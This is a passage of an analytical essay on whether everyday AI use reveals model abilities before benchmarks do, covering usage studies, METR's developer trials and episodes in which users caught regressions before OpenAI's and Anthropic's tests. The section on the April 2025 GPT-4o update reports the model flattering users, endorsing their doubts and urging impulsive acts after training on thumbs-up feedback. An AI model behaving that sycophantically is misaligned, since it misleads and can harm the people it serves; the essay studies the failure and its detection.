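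An automatic classifier sorted about 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. The messages came from the sixth month after each organisation adopted the product. More than half of the active users used it that week for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half for technical digital work. Early-career staff sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same company. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers did not try to judge the quality of the answers, so their study describes demand for the model but not its ability.

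One result is weak evidence about ability. The volume of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and fourfold among organisations that had joined by the start of that period. Use accelerated among old and new customers at the same time in early 2026, which is hard to explain by each company gradually getting used to the product. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the acceleration to developments that affected customers broadly, which could mean a better model, but also a new feature or a burst of publicity.

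Neither kind of study identifies shadow AI. The consumer records contain most of it, mixed with much permitted use that looks the same. In Anthropic's November sample, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, and all of them came from Free, Pro and Max accounts, the plans individuals sign up for. If Claude's labels are right, unsanctioned work use was at most 46% of the conversations, and the real share was smaller by an unknown amount.

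Enterprise records cover tools the employer has approved, but the employer may not have approved how they are used. Staff at Australian infrastructure operators, for example, used approved software for purposes nobody had assessed. The records also leave out companies without an Enterprise account. Chatterji and colleagues treat these companies as non-adopters in their financial comparisons, but note that the companies' staff may be using ChatGPT some other way. An employee who writes reports in the office version of ChatGPT and debugs spreadsheets in a private Claude account would appear in OpenAI's and Anthropic's records as two unrelated people.

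The consumer records are still the best available description of what shadow AI users ask for, assuming they ask for much the same things as other people working from private accounts. That assumption may fail for workers' most important tasks, because workers are especially reluctant to admit using AI for them. Nobody knows whether AI succeeds at those tasks more or less often than average.

If Anthropic asked its survey respondents whether their employer had approved the account they use for work, and linked the answers to usage records, it could compare the tasks and success rates of the two groups without anyone reading a conversation. People who would never tell their manager about unsanctioned use might report it in a survey their manager can't see. The data on that use would then come from records instead of from what workers remember doing.

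## Does everyday use run ahead of formal tests or behind them?

Everyday use runs ahead of most academic papers, which often describe models their readers have already replaced. But it runs behind the tests that developers and specialist organisations run around a model's release, which show abilities most users never use. Whether everyday use gives an early signal therefore depends on which tests and which users are compared.

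### Papers about models people have replaced

*Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers, measured how far behind those papers are. It fixed its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, then searched a database of scholarly work for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 that matched terms such as "ChatGPT". Of the 112,303 records it found, 18,574 tested a named model on practical work, such as medicine, law or coding, and reported a numerical result.

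They measured how dated each test was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score and puts GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model it tested from the score of the best model anyone could use at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers they could score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months apart, differ by 7.9 points, so the typical paper was very roughly a year behind. The gap widened by about four points a year.

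Those numbers depend on when the tests took place, which most papers don't report. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could read gave a date, and for the rest they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points. Comparing the tested model with the best one available on publication day, which is closer to a reader's position, raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52. The typical paper was behind under every assumption, but the gap ranged from a small step to more than a generation.

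Tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities add to the lag. Only 21% of papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was switched on, and fewer than 6% of papers on models that can use tools reported whether the models had access to any. Yet about half of all abstracts drew a conclusion about AI in general. Someone who reads that AI fails at a task and then watches a colleague complete it with a current chatbot may have seen an ability that no paper has yet reported.

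A test of an old model doesn't necessarily give a wrong answer, though. "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", the researchers write, and they did not re-run any of the tests. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested more dated models than papers with positive ones, but found no reliable difference. If dated models were producing most of the pessimism, a difference would probably have appeared. The audit also leaves out results that organisations publish only on their own websites, which are often the fastest to appear. METR published its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 less than four weeks after the model came out, so users may be months ahead of the journals but only weeks ahead of the specialists, if at all.

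### Work that benchmarks leave out

Tests also cover a small part of what people do for a living. The O*NET database contains 18,796 occupation-task pairs across 923 occupations (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*). GDPval, one of the broader benchmarks, has 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built from professional work in 44 occupations, fewer than one in twenty.

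Users who try AI in the other occupations do so before formal testers, but they may not find much ability there. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest attempt to test longer and more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

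Training a model by reward requires answers that a computer can check, so it is much harder when success is vague or slow to show. Benchmarks favour checkable tasks for the same reason, which means models are probably weaker at the work benchmarks leave out. The first person to try a model on that work will often see it fail.

### Seven times the thinking

The best-known evidence that everyday use lags comes from OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which measured the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, the short pieces of text in which a reasoning model writes out its working. Harder questions usually take more of them. OpenAI calls a user's total their "thinking capabilities".

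A comparison of subscribers to ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan, who all have access to the same reasoning models and tools, found that a subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median subscriber. The heavy user used almost three times as much per message, so they must also have sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's employees used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber.

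The ratio measures how unequal users are, not how far they are from a model's limits. If every subscriber doubled their use, the overhang would presumably shrink, but the ratio would still be seven. Tokens also measure effort rather than success, since a model can write thousands of them on a question it gets wrong. OpenAI concedes that its proxy does not measure the most the tools can do.

Critics doubt that the gap between what AI can do and how people use it is a problem. OpenAI reported that 19% of active ChatGPT Enterprise users had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* argues that these users may have no data to analyse, that nobody can infer a productivity gain from the figures, and that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted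 in Willison (2026), thinks talk of a gap lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it lacks clear "product-market fit", meaning a product that many people strongly want.

The commercial interest is plain, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the records, a worker who has no use for data analysis looks the same as one who doesn't know ChatGPT can do it. Researchers could tell them apart by showing a randomly chosen half of the non-users what the feature does and checking how many are using it a month later. Until somebody does that, low use fits both explanations, and each is probably true of some people.

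The overhang describes typical users, not the unusual ones who provide early warnings. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week when OpenAI published the report. If one in a hundred tested its limits, that would be more than eight million people, so a small share of users can be ahead of the tests even while median use lags far behind them.

### What else moves the figures

Usage can change while the models stay the same, and price is one reason. Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used thinking capabilities the most on average, ahead of those in many richer countries. OpenAI points out that $20 a month is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there may be unusually intensive users.

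AI use differs by country even when the product is the same. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) applies a classifier trained to recognise AI-written functions to more than 30 million code changes by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that other countries are catching up. The rising share in those countries mostly reflects the spread of tools that Americans already had.

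Restrictions on access can reduce the use of a model because it is highly capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company confined its Astra model to more secure systems after finding preliminary evidence on 7 August that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. Over the following week, the computing power used by Astra-class models in one kind of training and experiment fell by 59%, and increased use of other models made up about 85% of the loss. An analyst who saw only the fall might have concluded that researchers were disappointed with Astra.

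Launches are harder to interpret because they bring publicity and new features as well as new models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that the effect of AI tools on developers' output followed the timing of major model launches, as one would expect if use tracks ability. The form of the product also matters. The researchers estimate that tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of saved code changes by 40%, and that adding agents that edit code alongside the developer took the increase to 140%.

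People also get used to a tool and keep using it, whether or not it is the best way to do a particular job. METR encountered this problem when it tried to measure whether AI made programmers faster.

### What developers felt and what the clock showed

METR's 2025 trial tested how well developers could judge AI's effect on their speed. As Willison explains, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, took tasks from their own open-source projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. There were 246 tasks, according to the blogger Dubach. Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

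The slowdown result is out of date, but the participants were experts working on code they knew well, and even after doing the tasks they did not notice that they had been slowed down.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new ones' by 4%, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust either number, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

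Holding jobs back from a trial can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine five-hour jobs on which AI saves 10%, and one 20-hour job that AI reduces to two hours. Across all ten jobs, AI cuts 65 hours to 42.5, a saving of 35%. If the developer holds back the 20-hour job, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. Because of this effect, METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low. It believes developers gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but can't say how much more.

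Measures that avoid this problem depend on somebody's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median speed gain of three times and a 1.4- to 2-fold change in the value of their work. Looking back, they estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025, when the first trial, which found a slowdown, was under way. This contrast is a reason to doubt the estimates, although the respondents were not the developers in the trial and value isn't the same as speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

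A METR researcher also analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven colleagues (METR, 2026). The researcher had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared that with the time the person had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher calls these estimates a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain is substantially smaller.

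| Evidence | Who | Time on a task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the 2025 trial | 16 developers | 24% less |
| Estimate after the 2025 trial | The same 16 | 20% less |
| Measured in the 2025 trial | The same 16 | 19% more (2% to 39% more) |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 developers | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 developers | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |
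| METR's May 2026 survey | Survey respondents | About 67% less (three times as fast) |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 33% to 92% less, as an upper bound |

Users who say AI makes them faster are probably right now that the tools have improved, but their estimates of how much faster are still unreliable. A post saying that a new model doubled someone's speed is evidence that the person likes the model, but only weak evidence that their speed doubled. Finished work that others can inspect is better evidence.

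### More code and somewhat more software

Even people who judge their speed accurately may be judging only one part of their job. Demirer and colleagues combined public activity on GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's internal usage data for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because a developer who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

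Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, ending with agents that work unattended, saved 180% more code changes than they otherwise would have, worked on 50% more projects, and released 30% more software. The gap between code written and software released was widest when code was measured in lines, with agents working alongside a developer raising lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

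Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work that comes after the code. Somebody has to review a change, decide whether to accept it and prepare the release. They estimate how easily extra code can stand in for that work with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, one can't replace the other at all, and the higher the number, the easier replacement becomes. Their estimate is 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage, equal weights for code and human effort, and *x* times as much code as before, output becomes

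(0.5 × *x*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

times what it was. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. With 2.8 times as much code, output rises by 24%. With an unlimited amount of code, it rises by only 26%, because the reviewers are no faster.

Counting code changes overstates how much AI is delivering, while counting releases understates what it can do, because even excellent code from a model has to wait for a reviewer. More releases also don't guarantee more use. New apps became more common in the big app stores from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. It is unclear from the study whether the additional apps were poor or people just hadn't found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which is where much of the shadow AI coding would be.

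### The tasks OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work with coding agents come closer to tracking ability over time. An AI classifier reads the sessions, judges whether the agent succeeded, and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on the shorter ones.

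Most success rates from usage records can fall when a better model attracts harder work, and grouping tasks by length deals with this problem. Counting only unaided successes also matters, because people often intervene to help agents succeed. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one intervention.

The mix of tasks can still change within a group. In the November results, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers gave agents only those two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from a quarter to half of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 38.5% to 52% with no improvement in the model. Monitoring did grow as a share of the work researchers delegate in OpenAI's September data. This shift may explain some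 of the doubling, but probably not most of it, because the rise is large and appears in both groups.

OpenAI also noticed a sign it hadn't planned to measure. Researchers were posting fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. An employer that can't see its workers' private chatbot accounts could watch for the same thing. If the spreadsheet expert starts getting fewer questions, for example, people may be getting their answers elsewhere.

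These in-house figures are much lower than the benchmarks would suggest, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks mislead. Naam compared the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest model on 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure, which implies an in-house figure of about 12 minutes.

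The benchmark figure in this comparison is converted from Epoch index scores into a METR task length, not measured by METR, and the conversion adds error. Critics also told Naam that some real tasks are impossible. A vague request or a missing password makes an agent fail however short the task is, and an 80% threshold leaves little room for such failures. As a rough calculation, if three and six hours are typical lengths for OpenAI's two groups of tasks, success falls by 11 points each time the length doubles. Extending that line back gives 80% success at about 20 minutes. If 15% of the tasks were impossible and OpenAI removed them, the same calculation would give about 45 minutes, which is roughly double the original figure but far less than 33 times it.

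Most of the gap between test scores and performance at work is therefore probably real. Office tasks often lack the clear instructions and automatic checks that benchmark tasks have. On this evidence, models do much better on formal tests than they reliably do at work, even for the people who know them best.

### A fair test of the forecast

None of these studies shows whether usage records can predict a benchmark result. To find out, a researcher would have to use records from before a certain date to predict results from after it, then score the predictions. Nobody seems to have published such a study. Mouchel and colleagues come closest. They had language models rate how much AI could speed up each O*NET task, once without evidence and once with news stories and research abstracts to consult, then compared the ratings with occupations' observed exposure in Claude's records. The ratings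 made with evidence correlated 3.5% to 9.2% more strongly with the records. Because this compares usage with estimates of ability made at about the same time, it can't show which comes first.

A fair test would start with a list of abilities, each with a named benchmark, a passing score and a deadline. For example, one entry might be that some public model will reach 60% on a benchmark of customs paperwork by 1 June, up from today's best score of 35%. A team would then give each entry a probability, using only usage records and public posts from before the list closes.

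Somebody else should write the list of abilities to test. People tend to build benchmarks for abilities that users have already made famous, as happened with o3 working out where photos were taken, so a test of those alone would favour the users. The list should mix abilities that users talk about with ones they never mention, and the testers should try all of them so that they also find the ones users missed.

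The usage team's predictions should also be compared with a simple trend, because usage records should be credited only for what they add to it. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time of METR's time horizons. At that rate, a horizon of 5 hours would reach 5 × 2^(6/4), or about 14 hours, six months later. OpenAI, writing in January, put the doubling time at seven months, which gives about 9 hours. The doubling time has to be fixed beforehand, or the trend's supporters could pick whichever fits best.

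One way to score both forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the ability appears and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the ability appears and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If the usage team averaged 0.18 and the trend 0.20, the team's error would be a tenth lower than the trend's.

An average like that can hide false alarms, so the testers should count them separately. Suppose 15 of 40 abilities turn out to be real. The usage team had called 20 likely, including 12 of the real ones, so it caught 80% of the real abilities, but 40% of its alarms were false. The trend forecast listed 12 as likely, including 10 of the real ones, so it caught 67%, with 17% false alarms. A security team worried about missing a real ability would prefer the usage forecast, while a manager deciding which work to hand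 over to AI would be safer with the trend.

Forty entries would be too few to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one method is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, researchers would need about 93 forecasts from each, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same questions and tend to agree. Collecting that many would probably require pooling several model releases.

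The team should also say in advance what would count as failure. *Frontier Lag* is a good model because it stated beforehand which results would contradict its thesis, including a gap that was clearly shrinking and a majority of abstracts that disclosed the reasoning setting. It also reported the hypothesis that failed. In a forecasting test, the team would similarly promise to conclude that usage records add nothing if they don't predict better than the trend over the whole list.

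Access to the records is the main obstacle. METR saw internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers can't check the conclusions against it. A team without a company's cooperation could still run the test on public posts by collecting every claim that users make in the first week after a release and comparing them with the formal results once those are out.

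The trend in test scores would probably predict model abilities better than everyday use does in coding and maths, where tests are plentiful and progress has been steady. Everyday use is most likely to be the better guide for work such as customs paperwork, which no benchmark covers. Checking whether the users were right would require building a benchmark first.

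## Do users notice failures before developers' own tests do?

People who use a model every day often believe they can tell when it has got worse, without any benchmark. In three episodes between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic released changes that had passed their checks, users complained, and the company later confirmed the problem. The complaints rarely showed what had gone wrong, and in other episodes users complained just as strongly while engineers found little or nothing.

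Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. Only they have the logs, so outsiders can't check how many people complained or whether the companies left out other faults.

### The update that testers' numbers favoured

OpenAI sometimes updates the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

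The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they tried to reduce the flattery by editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

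The flattery probably came from training. During training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

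None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly looked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with everyone else's, and the small group liked the new version.

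An A/B test of this kind could hardly have caught the fault. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people used the product, which were much the same signals that had caused the problem in training. Someone told that a weak business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

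The one warning had come from experienced staff who chat with each new model before release, some of whom said that this model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well. Willison (2025) called this the biggest miss, since the company had trusted automated tests and A/B results over its own testers.

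OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and said that it would block a launch over personality or reliability problems even if the metrics looked good. That policy is sensible, but it will presumably also block some good models, because experienced testers are likely to have vague misgivings about many models that turn out fine. OpenAI has not published how often that happens, so nobody can yet estimate how many launches would be blocked unnecessarily.

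### Three bugs that looked like one

Some users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. By late August, persistent reports had led the company to open an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the worse answers to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing error begins to affect 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 |
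| 25–26 August | Two more faults begin |
| 29 August | A routine change in how requests spread across servers makes the routing error more common, and negative reports spike |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, the routing error affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 2 September | Engineers undo the change that was putting stray characters into answers |
| 4 September | Engineers fix the routing and undo the third fault for Claude Haiku 3.5 |
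| 8 September | Anthropic publishes a notice about degraded quality |
| 12 September | Engineers undo the third fault for Claude Opus 3, after user reports |

The routing error sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, while others saw nothing unusual. The fault that began on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code.

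The third fault was the hardest to find. Claude writes by choosing each token at random from a list of likely ones, and several chips have to produce the same list. Some of the calculations used less precise numbers than others, so the chips could rank different tokens as likeliest, and the likeliest token sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug's behaviour changed depending on whether debugging tools were on.

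Anthropic's benchmarks didn't show the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it writes a broken line of code and then fixes it, the answer still passes the test, but the user has seen the mistake. The company has also said it will now run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, which can reveal routing errors that tests run elsewhere can't.

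The reports were confusing because three faults produced different symptoms on different models at different rates, which together looked like random inconsistency. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when its engineers can read a conversation, particularly if the user hasn't submitted it as feedback. An engineer who read on a forum that Claude had become careless often couldn't look at the conversation behind the complaint.

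The delay looked like denial to people outside Anthropic. The AI news site The Decoder reported that by late August developers were sharing examples of poor output on Reddit, X and YouTube. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a post on a developer's blog, lists "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" and insists that users had not imagined the problems.

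### What a small fault does to the complaint rate

A short calculation shows why Anthropic could not easily distinguish the early reports from ordinary grumbling. Suppose that 1% of normal requests and 5% of faulty ones draw a complaint. Both rates are assumptions, since Anthropic has published neither. If a fraction *f* of all requests is faulty, the overall complaint rate is

(1 − *f*) × 1% + *f* × 5% = 1% + *f* × 4%

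A fault in 0.8% of requests, as on 5 August, raises the rate from 1.00% to 1.03%, and a fault in 16% of requests raises it to 1.64%.

A company with enough traffic could in principle detect even the smaller rise. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the company would need about 1.5 million requests from before the fault and as many from after it, compared with about 5,000 from each period for the larger rise. But that assumes users' habits stay constant. If the complaint rate normally drifts by 0.05 points from week to week, because of holidays or a viral angry post, the company can't distinguish a rise of 0.03 points from the drift, however much data it has.

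Reading the complaints would not have been much quicker. With 0.8% of requests faulty, only about one complaint in 26 would come from a faulty request. The other 25 would come from the usual causes, such as unclear prompts, bad luck and tasks that were too hard. With 16% faulty, about half of the complaints would come from faulty requests.

The dates are consistent with this. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, when the routing error began to affect more requests, though Anthropic gives no figures for the spike. The spike can't confirm the assumed rates, because the example leaves out the two faults that had started a few days earlier and the tendency of one forum complaint to encourage others. Even after the spike, Anthropic didn't immediately connect it with what looked like a standard change in server traffic.

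Grouping complaints by server would have helped far more than counting them. Assuming users complain about 5% of misrouted requests instead of 1%, a couple of hundred requests on the servers wrongly receiving them would usually reveal the difference. But Anthropic had no clear way to connect reports to its recent changes. In October 2025, OpenAI made it possible for engineers to trace a reported conversation with its coding agent, Codex, to the exact machine that had produced it.

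### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic's next episode involved the product around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's programming tool that also affected the related product Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Soon after the change, others said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

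On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to save money for users who returned to a session after an hour or more. The tool normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn too, so the model gradually lost that record. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tool. Some also noticed that they were reaching their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes was a side effect of the same bug. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

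On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited its new model, Opus 4.7, to 25 words between actions and 100 words in most final answers. The limits were meant to make the model less wordy, but they also made its code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The tests failed in a different way each time. For the effort setting, they had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind. This was the only fault that Anthropic's tests measured before users complained.

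The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, also hid it. Staff were using Claude Code constantly, but in a slightly different version from the one customers had. Anthropic has promised that more staff will use the public version.

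The word limit passed weeks of internal testing. When engineers investigated the complaints, they removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests. One of those tests showed a drop of 3%. Declines of that size are easy to miss. If a model's true success rate falls from 70% to 67%, a tester needs roughly 3,800 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

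Anthropic says that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and it credits the users who sent feedback from inside the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples. Engineers could not test vague complaints that Claude had become stupid.

The most detailed public report came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. index.vn's *Anthropic acknowledges technical errors that degraded Claude Code performance* dates it to 2 April and says that it covered 6,852 sessions. Laurenzo found that the model had begun reading much less code before editing it, with the ratio of file reads to edits falling from 6.6 to 2.0. By late February, the model's reasoning also appeared to have become about 67% shallower. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. He said that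 Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning, so less of it appeared in the logs.

Neither side was entirely right. Claude Code did get worse in March, but the fall in reasoning that Laurenzo measured came before 4 March, when the first of the three confirmed changes took effect, so those changes can't account for it. The change in display might explain why the logs contained less reasoning, but it wouldn't make a model read fewer files. Another possible cause is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced in early February to let Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason about each task. Anthropic's account doesn't list it as a fault.

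### Did the companies do it on purpose?

In both Claude episodes, many users suspected Anthropic of secretly weakening the model to save computing power, and the company denied it both times. In 2025 it said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

The confirmed faults of 2025 look like accidents. One of them put Thai characters into English answers, which would not help a company save computing power. But users who connected poor answers with busy servers were partly right, because the routing error became much more common after Anthropic changed how it spread traffic.

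In 2026 there was more reason for the suspicion. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company with recent outages, tighter usage limits at peak hours and fewer large data centre deals than some of its rivals. By the time Fortune published the article on 14 April, an Anthropic spokesperson had already denied that the company weakened models to cope with demand. Nine days later the company confirmed the three faults and repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models.

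That statement is hard to reconcile with the change of 4 March unless "model" means only the trained model and excludes the settings around it. Anthropic chose to make Claude Code think less by default and, based on its own tests, expected slightly worse answers. It announced the change in a pop-up and in its list of updates, but many users said they had not noticed. A user who complained in late March that Anthropic had reduced Claude's thinking on purpose was therefore correct. The further claim that it did so because it was short of computing power remains a guess, since less thinking also shortens waits and stretches customers' usage limits.

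### Complaints with little behind them

During the same weeks in 2026, a widely shared post accused Anthropic of weakening Opus 4.6, citing a benchmark as proof. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'*, explains that the model's accuracy on a test of made-up answers had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in about a week. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had used six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks common to both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of that difference came from a single invented answer. The timing also weakens the accusation, because by the retest Anthropic had corrected two of its three faults and had not yet introduced the last.

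OpenAI had searched for a fault much more thoroughly the previous autumn. Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on 15 September 2025, although neither staff use nor the main product statistics showed a problem. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team then moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 switches that controlled experimental features, sorted through over 100 reports a day and assigned a group of engineers to spend a week solely on proposing and testing explanations.

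OpenAI found no large fault in Codex that would explain a steady decline, but it did find smaller ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a summary, and each summary reduces accuracy somewhat. More sessions were reaching that point over time. Users were also connecting more external tools, which OpenAI advises against because simple setups do better in its tests.

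Much of the apparent decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex. In one of the smaller complaints, users said that tasks were taking longer, while OpenAI's measurements showed responses getting faster. Both can be right. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks and allowing more time at each attempt, so a task could take longer even though each response arrived sooner.

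The clearest wave of complaints without a known fault came in August 2024, when users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become less helpful. In a reply reproduced in Willison's post of 26 August (2024), Anthropic said that an initial investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had changed neither the model nor the systems running it. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that users had made similar complaints in April 2024, which Anthropic also denied, and that some later said performance was back to normal.

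Anthropic's evaluations missed three bugs in 2025, so the fact that it found no problem in 2024 is, by itself, weak evidence that there was none. Its statement that nothing had changed is stronger evidence, because every fault it confirmed in 2025 and 2026 began with a change.

Users can sincerely perceive a decline that hasn't happened. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which people get used to what once seemed magical and begin to notice the flaws. Chance can also make a model seem worse. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks of some kind, and someone gives it 20 of them a week. In about 3% of weeks, it will succeed on 12 or fewer. Among 100,000 people who use it this way, about 3,200 would see a success rate of 60% or lower in any given week, even though the model hadn't changed. If a few hundred of them posted on the same forum, their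 posts would look like evidence of a decline.

Three of the six waves of complaints described here had a substantial fault behind them. That proportion is a poor estimate for complaints in general, because a company is more likely to publish a long account when it has found a fault, and most small waves never reach a journalist.

### Which faults users are good at catching

The confirmed faults differ greatly in how long they lasted.

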